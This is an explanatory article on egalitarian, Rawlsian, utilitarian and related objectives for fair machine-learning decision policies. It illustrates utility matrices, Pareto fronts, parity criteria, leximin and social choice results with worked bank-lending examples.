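# Egalitarian and Rawlsian objectives for fair machine-learning decision policies

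## Whose utilities does a decision policy distribute?

Fair machine learning studies how predictive models, and the decisions organisations make with them, affect different groups of people. It usually concerns consequential decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or medical treatment. An organisation that uses a model to make these decisions has its own goal, such as profit, but in pursuing it also distributes benefits and harms among the people it decides about. Part of the field borrows from political philosophers' answers about what makes a distribution just. "Egalitarian" approaches mostly consider the inequality between groups, while "Rawlsian" approaches, named after the American philosopher John Rawls, consider how the worst-off group fares. Both require a measure of how well each group does under a given decision policy, which is a rule that turns what the organisation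 knows about a person into a decision or the probability of one.

### From score to decision to outcome

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) sets out, in simplified form, the pipeline that most of these systems share. For example, a bank has records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid. A model trained on those records estimates each new applicant's probability of repayment, p, which serves as the applicant's score. The policy then converts the score into a decision, in the simplest case by accepting everyone above a cut-off. The bank must decide before it can know the outcome (repayment or default). If it refuses an applicant, nobody ever observes the outcome, although it still makes sense to ask whether that person would have repaid.

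Scores can be wrong because past records may contain errors or old prejudices, or because the model may predict the wrong thing. Baumann describes a widely used health-care algorithm that took a patient's costs as a proxy for medical need and so favoured white patients over Black patients. The rest of this section assumes that the scores are right on average, so that seven in ten applicants with a score of 0.7 would repay. The bank must still choose a policy, because a probability alone does not determine whom to accept.

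Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, distinguish three roles around such a policy. The decision maker (the bank) sets the policy and pursues its own objective. The decision subjects (the applicants) are affected by it. A social planner judges how the policy distributes benefit and harm among the subjects. The planner is a concept from welfare economics. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, explain that it may be a real body or a fictitious one that represents society's preferences. A regulator or the bank's own management could fill the role. The role is separate because the bank's profit does not reflect who bears the harm, and because the applicants, who compete for the same money, do not share a single view of what would be fair.

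### Two utility matrices and two cut-offs

A binary decision and a binary outcome give four cases. A utility matrix assigns each case a number for how much it benefits or harms one party. The applicant's numbers below come from *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), and the bank's are illustrative.

| Case | Applicant | Bank |
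|---|---|---|
| Gets the loan and repays | +10 | +1 |
| Gets the loan and defaults | −5 | −2 |
| Meets refusal, would have repaid | −1 | 0 |
| Meets refusal, would have defaulted | 0 | 0 |

Hertweck and colleagues give a reason for each utility value they assign to the applicant. An applicant who repays has had the use of the money, while one who defaults ends up in debt. A refused applicant who could have repaid loses some time but, they assume, finds another lender, so the harm is small. An applicant who would have defaulted loses nothing by being refused. Stakeholders and experts would have to agree on these judgements, and other people might well choose other values.

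With the matrices fixed, the rest is arithmetic. An applicant with score p who gets the loan can expect

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5,

and one who does not get it can expect −p. The gain from acceptance is the difference between the two:

(15p − 5) − (−p) = 16p − 5.

This is positive when p is above 5/16, or 0.3125. For the bank, refusal is worth nothing and acceptance is worth

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2,

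which is positive when p is above 2/3, about 0.667.

Both gains are straight lines in p, and *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) shows that this holds for any pair of matrices. Write v(d, y) for the utility of decision d (1 for acceptance) and outcome y (1 for repayment). The gain from acceptance is then αp + β, with α = v(1,1) − v(1,0) + v(0,0) − v(0,1) and β = v(1,0) − v(0,0). The paper requires the decision maker's matrix to be sensible, meaning the bank would accept a person it knew would repay and refuse one it knew would default, which puts the bank's cut-off between 0 and 1. It places no such condition on the subjects' matrix, since a decision can affect people in any way.

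Here is what the two lines give for five applicants.

| Score p | Applicant's gain from acceptance | Bank's gain from acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.8 | −1.40 |
| 0.35 | +0.6 | −0.95 |
| 0.50 | +3.0 | −0.50 |
| 0.65 | +5.4 | −0.05 |
| 0.80 | +7.8 | +0.40 |

At 0.20 the bank and the applicant are both better off with a refusal, and at 0.80 both are better off with a loan. Their interests conflict only for applicants between 0.3125 and 0.667, who would benefit from loans that cost the bank money. The conflict is much sharper at the low end of that range. At 0.35 the bank loses nearly one unit for a small benefit to the applicant, while at 0.65 a loan costs the bank almost nothing and helps the applicant a lot.

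Adding the two columns would be a mistake, because the applicant's units and the bank's units have no common scale. Multiplying either matrix by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all its entries, does not move that party's cut-off.

The width of the disputed range depends heavily on the bank's matrix. In the lending example of Hertweck and colleagues, the bank earns 10 per cent interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole sum on a default, so it breaks even only at p = 1/1.1, about 0.91. With the same applicants, that bank would be in conflict with everyone from 0.31 to 0.91. Wilms and Heitz use a bank that gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses only 0.5 on a default, so its cut-off is 0.33 and the conflict almost disappears.

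### Group utility and the Pareto front

A planner concerned with groups, such as women and men, needs one number for each group. The standard choice is the average expected utility of its members. For group g under policy π,

U(g, π) = E( u(D, Y) | group = g ),

where u is the subjects' utility matrix, D the decision and Y the outcome. With the loan matrix this becomes the average, over the members of the group, of

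a(p) × (16p − 5) − p,

where a(p) is the chance that the policy accepts someone with score p. The last term does not depend on the policy. It is there because refusal hurts people who would have repaid, so a bank that refused everybody would do slightly more harm to the group with the better scores.

In this example, groups A and B have four applicants each. The scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in A, and 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 in B. If the bank accepts everyone above its own cut-off of 0.667, it lends to two people in A and one in B. Group A's utility is then (9.4 + 7.8)/4 − 0.6 = 3.7, and group B's is 6.2/4 − 0.45 = 1.1.

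A shared policy applies one rule to everybody, whatever their group. A group-specific policy may use a separate rule for each group, for instance a lower cut-off in group B. It can respond to group differences that a shared rule has to ignore, but it can treat people with the same score differently depending on their group, which the law may forbid. The distinction is less clear in practice. Wilms and Heitz point out that a model without access to group membership can partly reconstruct it from correlated features and end up with different effective cut-offs for different groups.

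Suppose the bank wants to do better by group B. It can lower the cut-off to 0.5 for that group alone, or for everyone.

| Policy | Utility of A | Utility of B | Bank's utility per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cut-off 0.667 | 3.70 | 1.10 | 0.150 |
| Cut-off 0.667 for A, 0.5 for B | 3.70 | 1.85 | 0.0875 |
| Shared cut-off 0.5 | 4.45 | 1.85 | 0.025 |

Comparing such policies takes a fairness measure F(π), which condenses the group utilities into a single number. Several measures are in use, and the choice among them matters a great deal; for now, let F be the utility of the worse-off group. Let M(π) be the bank's expected utility. Then policy π′ Pareto-dominates policy π if

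M(π′) ≥ M(π) and F(π′) ≥ F(π), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

(If the measure is one to be minimised, such as a gap between groups, the inequality for F turns round.) A policy is Pareto-optimal within a class of policies if nothing in that class dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of pairs (M(π), F(π)) that the Pareto-optimal policies reach:

front = { (M(π), F(π)) : no π′ in the class dominates π }.

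In the example, the shared cut-off of 0.5 is dominated, because the group-specific policy does just as well by the worse-off group and leaves the bank with more. Neither of the two remaining policies dominates the other. Moving from the first to the second raises group B from 1.10 to 1.85 and costs the bank 0.0625 per applicant, and whether that is a good exchange is a question of values. The front also depends on which class of policies is considered. If the law ruled out group-specific policies, the shared cut-off of 0.5 would no longer be compared with the policy that dominates it here.

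This front compares policies by the decision maker's utility and the planner's measure, so what counts as an improvement depends on the measure. Economists ordinarily use "Pareto" for comparisons between individuals, where a state is efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A policy on the front may also be unusable. When Hertweck and colleagues computed a front for their lending example, the bank made an expected loss at most points.

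### Equal claims, and the standard parity metrics

So far every applicant has counted towards the group average. One might object that a bank owes something to people who would repay and much less, or nothing, to people who would not. Hertweck and colleagues handle this with what they call a claim differentiator: a feature that separates people with different moral claims to utility. Need, merit or contribution could each serve, depending on the context. The planner then compares groups only among people with the same claim. If J is the feature and j its value, group utility becomes

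E( u(D, Y) | J = j, group = g ).

In the lending example, the stakeholders choose repayment, so J is the outcome Y and only people who repay (Y = 1) count. Under the loan matrix, these people get a utility of +10 from a loan and −1 from a refusal. If the bank accepts a share t of them, their average utility is 10t − (1 − t) = 11t − 1.

Comparing only would-be repayers can change the gap between groups considerably. Under the group-specific policy above, the utilities of groups A and B were 3.70 and 1.85. The expected share of would-be repayers who get a loan is 1.7/2.4, or 71 per cent, in group A and 1.2/1.8, or 67 per cent, in group B, so their average utilities are about 6.8 and 6.3. Most of the gap disappears because much of it came from the harm of default, which this comparison leaves out and which falls more heavily on group B's accepted applicants.

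*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of the best-known fairness criteria in machine learning are special cases of the same formula. Both criteria require equality between groups, but they differ in the matrix and the claim differentiator.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the same acceptance rate in every group. If every accepted person has a utility of 1 and every refused person 0, whatever the outcome, and there is no claim differentiator, group utility is the acceptance rate, so equalizing it gives demographic parity. Any other matrix also works if acceptance has one value for everyone and refusal has another. The loan matrix fails this condition because a loan is worth +10 to one person and −5 to another. The group-specific policy in the table accepts half of each group, so it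 satisfies demographic parity, but group A gets twice the utility of group B.

Equality of opportunity requires the same acceptance rate among those who would repay. It follows from setting J = Y and j = 1, as long as acceptance and refusal have different values for these people and those values are the same in both groups. The loan matrix meets these conditions here, because 11t − 1 is equal across groups exactly when t is, and the −5 for default is not part of the calculation.

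Baumann and colleagues use these derivations to show the assumptions behind each criterion. A bank that adopts equality of opportunity for women and men assumes that a loan benefits all repayers equally, that only repayers have a legitimate claim, and that it may disregard what happens to defaulters. All three assumptions are disputable. The assumption behind demographic parity, that acceptance is equally good for everyone, can cause harm. Their example is a cancer drug with serious side effects for some patients. They put the loss from a year of untreated illness at 0.4, the loss from treatment with side effects at 0.8, and the loss from successful treatment at zero. If p is the chance of avoiding side effects, treatment changes a patient's expected utility by 0.8p − 0.4, so it helps only when p is above 0.5. The hospital happens to use the same cut-off, for reasons of cost, so its interests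 don't conflict with those of its patients. But patients from the minority group have lower scores and so receive the drug less often. If the hospital equalised treatment rates by treating more of them, it would have to include patients with p below 0.5, whom the drug can be expected to harm.

### Why accuracy is a poor stand-in

Machine-learning models are usually trained and judged on accuracy, the share of cases they get right. Gupta and colleagues note that a decision maker maximises accuracy when the utility matrix assigns 1 to each correct decision and 0 to each mistake. The gain from acceptance is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the cut-off is 0.5.

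In the loan example, a cut-off of 0.5 suits neither the bank nor the applicants. The bank would lose money on everyone it accepted between 0.5 and 0.667, and the rule would still turn away applicants between 0.3125 and 0.5 who stood to gain. This happens because accuracy treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. For the applicant, a default is five times as bad as a wrongful refusal, while the bank loses 2 on a default and only the missed profit on a wrongful refusal. Accuracy also gives equal credit for refusing a future defaulter and making a loan that is repaid, though the first is worth 0 to the applicant and the second is worth 10. These problems arise even though the example assumes the scores are correct.

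Rosenfeld and Xu interpret accuracy as an implicit welfare function in which everyone gets the same utility from being predicted correctly and carries the same weight. Their example is a school that offers students extra help before a final exam and trains a model to predict whom the help will benefit. Maximising accuracy ignores which students receive the help and how much passing would matter to each of them. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) starts from the same problem, that higher accuracy means more correct predictions but does not determine who gets them.

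How much this matters in practice depends on the utilities, but Gupta and colleagues found a clear effect on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applications that fairness researchers often use. They first searched for the policies with the best trade-offs between accuracy and equality of opportunity, then calculated the bank's profit and the applicants' utilities under those policies. The policies covered only a small part of the possible trade-offs between profit and applicants' utilities, and better ones often existed. Searching directly over the utilities produced a much wider choice. Some utility matrices do yield prediction-based criteria. For instance, a bank that lost as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan would set its cut-off at exactly 0.5. Gupta and colleagues therefore do not conclude that prediction-based criteria are wrong.

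## What do "egalitarian" and "Rawlsian" mean as formulas?

A utility matrix gives each group a number, but a planner needs a single number for all the groups to rank policies. Fair machine learning mostly uses three formulas to compute that number. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the expected utilities of n people under a policy π, and U₁, …, Uₘ the average utilities of the m groups they belong to.

- Sum objective: maximise (1/n) × Σᵢ uᵢ, the mean utility of all the people. With a fixed population this gives the same ranking as the plain sum.
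- Equality objective: minimise Σ |U_g − U_h| over all pairs of groups g and h, the sum of the gaps between groups.
- Maximin objective: maximise min(U₁, …, Uₘ), the utility of the worst-off group.

The social planner in Gupta and colleagues' work uses either the gaps between groups or the minimum across groups. The following policies, for three groups of equal size, show how differently the two formulas can rank the same options.

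| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Mean | Sum of gaps | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 16 | 2 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The mean ranks the policies P, Q, R from best to worst. The sum of gaps ranks them R, Q, P, and the minimum ranks them Q, R, P, so each formula selects a different policy. The sum of gaps ranks R above Q even though all three groups are worse off under R. Philosophers call this levelling down.

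Different measures of the gap can rank the same outcomes differently. With three groups, the sum of absolute pairwise gaps is twice the distance between the best-off and the worst-off group, so the middle group's position doesn't matter. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) averages the squared differences instead, which makes the middle group's position matter, so utilities of 1, 2.5 and 4 are more equal than 1, 1 and 4. Baumann and colleagues use the absolute difference between two groups and mention the ratio as an alternative. Utilities of 1 and 2 are more equal than 5 and 8 by the difference, but less equal by the ratio.

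### Three readings of "egalitarian"

Gupta and colleagues call the sum of gaps egalitarian. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues also use the word for equality between groups, which is its most common meaning in fair machine learning. In social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences or welfare into one ranking, the "egalitarian" rule maximises the utility of the worst-off person. Caiata and colleagues follow this convention, using "egalitarian welfare" for the minimum and "inequality minimisation" for the gap. Readers who compare the two literatures can easily confuse the terms, because what one paper calls egalitarian another calls Rawlsian. In the table above, the "egalitarian" policy is R in the first sense and Q in the second.

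"Egalitarian" could also mean "giving everybody equal weight". The sum would then be the egalitarian formula, since an extra unit of utility adds the same amount to it whoever receives the unit. In *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, Rigobon (2023) observes that a designer who minimises total prediction error weighs everyone's needs equally, and asks whether this could be fair. But Rigobon calls this designer utilitarian and reserves "egalitarian" for methods that push some statistic towards equality across groups. The sum is normally called utilitarian, and equal weighting is more a possible meaning of "egalitarian" than an established one.

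"Rawlsian" has a more stable meaning than "egalitarian" and nearly always refers to maximising the smallest utility. Papers that work with losses or error rates sometimes use "minimax" instead, which means minimising the largest loss. The two are equivalent if a person's utility is minus their loss. Rawls's own principle concerns what he called primary goods, such as income and liberties, and comes with conditions that the formula leaves out.

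### Leximin

Maximin often produces ties because it depends only on the utility of the worst-off. In the loan example, group B's utility is 1.85 under both the group-specific policy and the shared cut-off of 0.5, so maximin ranks the two policies equally, even though group A does better under the shared cut-off.

Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, breaks such ties. It sorts the utilities under each policy from lowest to highest and compares the two lists place by place. At the first place where they differ, the policy with the higher utility is better. If they never differ, the policies are equally good. In the loan example, the lists are (1.85, 3.70) and (1.85, 4.45), so leximin ranks the shared cut-off higher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Rawls endorsed this version of maximin.

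The change also affects which policies are Pareto-optimal. With the minimum as the fairness measure, the group-specific policy dominated the shared cut-off of 0.5. Under leximin, the shared cut-off is fairer but costs the bank 0.0625 more per applicant, so neither policy dominates the other.

A drawback of leximin is that it lacks continuity, as Blackorby and Bossert (2004) describe in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*: a tiny change in one person's utility can reverse a ranking. Leximin prefers (5, 100) to (5, 6), but if the worse-off person in the first pair loses 0.001, it prefers (5, 6), however much the other person loses. Maximin would then also choose (5, 6), but it ranked the original pairs as equal, so its ranking does not reverse. It follows that no single-number formula can reproduce the leximin ranking over all possible utilities. A designer can still sort a finite list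 of policies by leximin, but cannot plot it on the fairness axis of a graph as they could the minimum or the gap. This may be one reason experiments tend to use plain maximin.

### People or groups

A mean can be a mean over people or a mean over groups, and when the groups differ in size these are different objectives. If group g has n_g members, the mean over people is

Σ (n_g / n) × U_g,

so each group counts in proportion to its size. The mean over groups is

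(1/m) × Σ U_g,

in which every group counts the same. In the second formula a single member of group g has a weight of 1/(m × n_g), and this is larger the smaller the group.

Suppose group A has 900 members, group B has 100, and everyone starts with a utility of 3. A new policy raises A to 4 and lowers B to 1. The mean over people rises to 3.7, but the mean over groups falls to 2.5 because it gives each member of B nine times as much weight as each member of A. Rigobon defines a family of objectives that runs from the mean to the worst case, with one version that averages over n people and another that averages over m groups regardless of size. Here, "sum objective" refers to the mean over people, since only that mean weights each person equally. The gap and the minimum also ignore size when applied to groups, so a group of ten people can determine the minimum just as a group of ten thousand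 can.

The minimum can also be taken over either people or groups. Social choice theory defines maximin for individuals, while most fair machine-learning papers apply it to group averages. Rigobon points out that the group version is Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them, because one member's gain can offset another's loss in the same group.

In the loan example, the two versions give priority to different groups. Under the group-specific policy, group B is worse off on average, but the person with the lowest expected utility is in group A. That person is the refused applicant with a score of 0.5, whose expected utility is −0.5. The refused applicants in group B, with scores of 0.4 and 0.2, have expected utilities of −0.4 and −0.2. The shared cut-off of 0.5 gives the applicant in group A a loan, which raises the lowest expected utility to −0.4. Maximin over people therefore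 favors the shared cut-off, while maximin over groups ranks the two policies equally. These utilities are expectations at the time of the decision. Once the outcomes are known, the worst-off people are the borrowers who defaulted, at −5, and the only policy certain to avoid that result is to lend to nobody.

Rigobon prefers the individual version partly because it needs no group labels and cannot hide a badly treated subgroup inside a good average. But individual fairness is hard to measure and may not carry over from the training data to new people. A strict individual maximin designer also judges the whole model by the case it predicts worst, an outlier that a data scientist would often discard.

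### What has to be comparable

All three formulas combine different people's numbers, which only makes sense if the numbers are comparable, but the formulas require different kinds of comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes comparisons of levels (Ann is better off than Ben), units (Ann gains twice as much from the change as Ben loses) and zero points (Ann is above some fixed line, such as a life of poverty, and Ben is below it).

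The standard way to find out which comparisons a formula uses is to change the scale and see whether the ranking survives. Suppose first that units are comparable but levels are not. Each group's zero point is then arbitrary, so a planner may add a constant to one group's utilities without changing anything real. Add 6 to group 1 in the table of policies P, Q and R:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Mean | Sum of gaps | Minimum |
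|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Q | 11 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| R | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 |

The mean still ranks them P, Q, R, because every total has risen by the same 6 units. But P has moved from last to first under both the gap and the minimum. So if levels are not comparable, neither formula has a stable meaning.

Now suppose that levels are comparable but units are not. One group can be better off than another, but there is no fact about how much better off. The planner may then apply any increasing function to the utilities, such as the logarithm, provided it is the same one for everybody. A sum of logarithms ranks policies in the same order as the product of the original numbers, and the products in the original table are 180 for P, 200 for Q and 64 for R. Q now ranks above P, reversing their order under the original sum, so the ranking by the sum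 depends on the units. The ranking by the minimum stays the same, because an increasing function leaves the worst-off at the bottom. The ranking by the gap can change. Groups at 1 and 3 are closer together than groups at 7 and 10, but after taking logarithms they are further apart. Only a gap of exactly zero is sure to stay the same, since equal numbers stay equal.

| What is comparable between people | Changes of scale that must not matter | Mean | Gap | Minimum |
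|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a different increasing function for each person | fails | fails | fails |
| Units only | a × u + b, with the same a for all but any b | works | fails | fails |
| Levels only | the same increasing function for all | fails | fails, except for exact equality | works |
| Units and levels | a × u + b, with the same a and b for all | works | works | works |

Comparing units means knowing the ratios between people's gains and losses, not just which is larger. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, gives a case with three people, in which the first gains more from a change than either of the others loses. Whether the total rises depends on the ratios. If the gain is 10, the total rises with losses of 4 each but falls with losses of 6 each.

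### From comparisons to formulas

Some theorems go in the opposite direction, starting from what is comparable and deriving the formula. They build on a result that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow looked for a method of turning individuals' rankings of the options into one social ranking that would meet four conditions. The method must work for all possible individual rankings. The social ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking must place it higher. No single person may dictate the result. Arrow proved that no method meets all four conditions.

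Amartya Sen replaced the rankings with numerical utilities in 1970, which made it possible to ask what more information would achieve. Numbers alone do not help, as Sen showed; the impossibility remains unless some comparison between people is allowed. With comparisons, Roberts reports, the possible rules are few:

- If only units are comparable, Arrow's conditions leave weighted sums of utilities. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved this in 1977. Adding anonymity, the condition that it must not matter who is who, makes the weights equal and gives the ordinary sum.
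- If only levels are comparable, anonymity leads to rules that look at a single position in the order from worst-off to best-off. This could be the bottom, the middle or the top. Requiring that people with less utility count at least as much as people with more leaves the bottom position, which is maximin.

Blackorby and Bossert describe a 1978 theorem by Robert Deschamps and Gevers for the case where both units and levels are comparable. It applies to societies of at least three people and assumes anonymity and three other conditions: a change that benefits someone and harms nobody must count as an improvement, the rule must not have an extreme preference for inequality, and people whom a choice does not affect must have no influence on it. Only leximin and the sum satisfy all four conditions, apart from some freedom in how to rank options with equal sums. Replacing the condition on inequality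 with continuity leaves only the sum, while keeping it but allowing only comparisons of levels leaves only leximin.

These results support the sum and the minimum more strongly than the gap. None of the theorems could lead to the equality objective, because they all require that a change which benefits everyone is an improvement, and the gap violates this requirement when it ranks R above Q. Someone who cares about equality for its own sake may reject the requirement, so this doesn't refute the equality objective, but the objective does need a separate defence or a second criterion beside it. The 1978 theorem also has limited force for the many fairness studies that compare just two groups, because its proof needs the condition about unaffected people, which adds nothing when there are only two parties.

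Roberts also points out that even full comparison of units and levels limits how a planner can treat inequality. Suppose a planner considers (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally good. Halving all distances from 10 turns the second pair into (9, 12), and doubling them turns it into (6, 18). Both are permitted changes of scale, so the planner must consider each of these pairs as good as (10, 10). A planner therefore cannot accept small inequalities and become stricter as they grow. The planner also cannot treat a poor society differently from a rich one, because adding the same amount to everybody's utility must not change the ranking. Doing either would require utilities with a meaningful zero point.

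In practice, fair machine learning satisfies these requirements by assumption. A designer who writes one utility matrix for all applicants might value a repaid loan at +10 and a default at −5 for each of them, which makes utility levels and units comparable across applicants. d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, describe choosing such numbers as a preparatory stage, in which an observer settles on comparable utilities before any of the theory applies. Others may disagree with the observer's choice.

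Baumann and colleagues allow a separate matrix for each group, citing Sen's argument that the same resources do not give everyone the same real options. A designer who does this has to put the matrices on a common scale. Adding a constant to all four entries of one group's matrix does not change which members of that group benefit from a loan, but it can change which group is worst off. How hard it is to find a common scale depends on what the numbers represent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparisons of felt happiness are harder to justify than comparisons of resources or of what people are able to do.

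### Priority and sufficiency

Prioritarianism lies between maximising the sum and maximising the minimum. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It usually maximises Σ uᵢʳ, with r between 0 and 1, so that each extra unit of utility adds less than the one before. With r = 0.5, policy P still comes first, at 7.58 against 7.30 for Q; with r = 0.1, Q is narrowly ahead. This formula needs a meaningful zero point. If everybody's utility rises by 100, P comes first again even with r = 0.1, although the differences between the groups stay the same. The formula also has no obvious meaning for negative utilities, which the loan matrix contains. Baumann and colleagues use a simpler version for two groups, k × U_worst + U_better with k greater than 1. It equals the sum when k = 1, approaches maximin as k grows, and doesn't need a zero point. Caiata and colleagues include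 a similar formula for any number of people, the generalised Gini index, in which the worst-off person has a weight of 1, the next ½, the next ¼ and so on.

Whether a formula is prioritarian or utilitarian depends on what u measures. Adding up the square roots of people's incomes gives priority to the poor if u is income, but it is an ordinary utilitarian sum if a person's utility is the square root of their income. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that rational observers can disagree completely about how quickly utility should level off as income rises, and that the ranking of income distributions depends heavily on this rate.

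Sufficientarianism requires only that everyone has enough. Baumann and colleagues express it as the constraint U_g ≥ t for every group g, where t is the threshold. With t = 4.5, only policy Q passes. With t = 3, Q and R both pass, and the formula does not rank them. With t = 6, no policy passes, and the constraint does not show which failure is least bad. One remedy is to count how many fall below the threshold, as simple poverty statistics do. At t = 6, that count is one group under P, two under Q and three under R, so P ranks first even though it has the worst-off group of any policy. The count requires knowing only who is below the threshold.

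### Curvature

The formulas also differ in how they score the average of two distributions. A formula is concave if the average of two distributions never scores lower than the average of their scores, and convex if it never scores higher. Caiata and colleagues illustrate the difference with three people who share a choice between two options. The first gives them utilities of (1, 1, 0) and the second gives (0, 0, 1), so choosing each half the time gives everyone an expected utility of 0.5.

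| | First option | Second option | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sum of gaps | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The sum is linear, and therefore both concave and convex, so the mixture's sum is always exactly halfway between the sums of the two options. The minimum, which a planner maximises, is concave, and here it is higher for the mixture than for either option. The planner minimises the sum of gaps, which is convex and here is smaller for the mixture than for either option. Both kinds of curvature can therefore make a mixture better than either option. Gupta and colleagues base their analysis of randomised policies on this property.

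Both prioritarian formulas are concave, the power version because each term is concave and the two-group version because it equals the sum plus (k − 1) times the minimum. The sufficientarian constraint is convex, since any mixture of two distributions that give every group at least t also gives every group at least t. The number of groups below the threshold is neither concave nor convex. With t = 5, the distributions (0, 10) and (10, 0) each leave one group below the threshold, but their average, (5, 5), leaves none, which rules out concavity. Convexity fails because (5, 5) leaves no groups below the threshold and (0, 5) leaves one, for an average of one half, while the equal mixture of the two, (2.5, 5), leaves one.

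## What does each objective choose at the same cost to the decision maker?

A fairer lending policy usually costs the bank money, so one way to compare the three objectives is to fix that cost and see who gets a loan under each. Under the earlier loan matrices, accepting an applicant with score p has an expected value of 16p − 5 for the applicant and 3p − 2 for the bank. Refusing the applicant has an expected value of −p for the applicant.

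Group A has 60 strong applicants with a score of 0.9 and 40 weaker ones with a score of 0.5. Group B has 20 strong applicants with a score of 0.9 and 80 weaker ones with a score of 0.4. The bank may use a separate rule for each group, and it may accept only some of the applicants who share a score, picking them by lot.

The bank profits most by accepting only the 80 strong applicants, each worth 0.7, for a total profit of 56. Group A's utility is then 0.6 × 9.4 − 0.74 = 4.90 and group B's is 0.2 × 9.4 − 0.50 = 1.38. All 120 weaker applicants would gain from a loan, but the bank would expect to lose money on each.

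### What 20 units of profit buy

Suppose the bank agrees to give up 20 units, leaving it with 36. A planner can spend those 20 units in three relevant ways.

| Change to the policy | Cost to the bank per person | Effect on that person | Effect per unit of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a weaker applicant in A | 0.5 | +3.0 | +6.0 |
| Accept a weaker applicant in B | 0.8 | +1.4 | +1.75 |
| Refuse a strong applicant in A | 0.7 | −9.4 | −13.4 |

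A planner with the sum objective spends profit where each unit produces the largest total gain. The largest gain is 6.0 per unit, in group A, so the money pays for loans to all 40 of that group's weaker applicants. The gain per unit depends only on the applicants' score, not on their group, and is larger here because 0.5 is closer to the bank's cut-off than 0.4.

A maximin planner counts only gains to group B, because B remains worse off throughout. Only loans to B's weaker applicants serve this objective, and 20 units cover 25 of them.

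A planner with the equality objective wants to close the gap of 3.52 between the groups. For each unit of profit the bank gives up, lending to weaker applicants in B raises the lower group by 1.75, while refusing strong applicants in A lowers the higher group by 13.4. Refusals close almost eight times as much of the gap for the same lost profit, so the planner has the bank turn away about 29 of A's strong applicants.

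| Policy | Bank's profit | Utility of A | Utility of B | Mean | Gap | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own best | 56 | 4.90 | 1.38 | 3.14 | 3.52 | 1.38 |
| Sum | 36 | 6.10 | 1.38 | 3.74 | 4.72 | 1.38 |
| Maximin | 36 | 4.90 | 1.73 | 3.32 | 3.17 | 1.73 |
| Equality | 36 | 2.21 | 1.38 | 1.80 | 0.83 | 1.38 |

The sum objective widens the gap, because every new loan goes to the group that was already better off. Maximin narrows the gap a little as a side effect of helping B. Compared with the bank's own policy, the equality objective leaves group B unchanged and makes both group A and the bank worse off.

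### Where the fronts end

All three fronts start at the policy that is best for the bank. Each ends where its fairness measure cannot improve further, however much more the bank gives up.

| Objective | Bank's profit at the end | Utility of A | Utility of B | Value reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 29.8 | 1.38 | 1.38 | gap of 0 |
| Maximin | −8 | 4.90 | 2.50 | minimum of 2.50 |
| Sum | −28 | 6.10 | 2.50 | mean of 4.30 |

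The equality front is the shortest. The bank can remove the gap completely by turning away about 37 of A's strong applicants, and it keeps more than half its profit. Equality is the cheapest kind of fairness if a planner compares only the cost of satisfying each objective in full, because it requires no new loans.

The maximin front ends when the bank has accepted everyone in group B, at a loss of 8. The sum front bends after the first 20 units, which fund loans to A's weaker applicants and yield 6.0 per unit. After that, only B's weaker applicants are left, and loans to them yield 1.75 per unit. The sum front ends when the bank lends to all 200 people and loses 28. A bank that had to break even would stop earlier on both fronts. It could raise B to 2.36 under maximin, or raise the mean to about 4.06 under the sum objective, which would leave B at 2.01.

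At the end of the maximin front, the 40 weaker applicants in A still have no loans. Lending to them would cost the bank another 20 and leave the minimum at 2.50, so a maximin planner has no reason to ask for it. Leximin's tie-break favors lending to them, and the last policy under leximin is the same as the sum objective's.

### When the sum and maximin agree

More generally, if the bank's profit did not count, lending to everybody would give both groups the most they can get, which would maximise both the mean and the minimum.

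Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, prove a general version for prediction errors. They study two groups and a designer who cares only about the groups' error rates. If the algorithm's inputs reveal which group a person belongs to, the achievable pairs of group errors form a rectangle, and one corner gives both groups their lowest possible error. A designer who minimises total error picks that corner. Liang and colleagues also define a frontier of outcomes where reducing either group's error, or the gap between the two errors, would increase another of these three quantities. In this case, the frontier is a line that starts at the corner. Along it, the worse-off group keeps its lowest possible error while the better-off group's error rises, so every point is optimal under maximin. In the loan example without the bank, the corresponding line runs from utilities of 6.10 for A and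 2.50 for B to 2.50 for both, and each step along it harms A without helping B.

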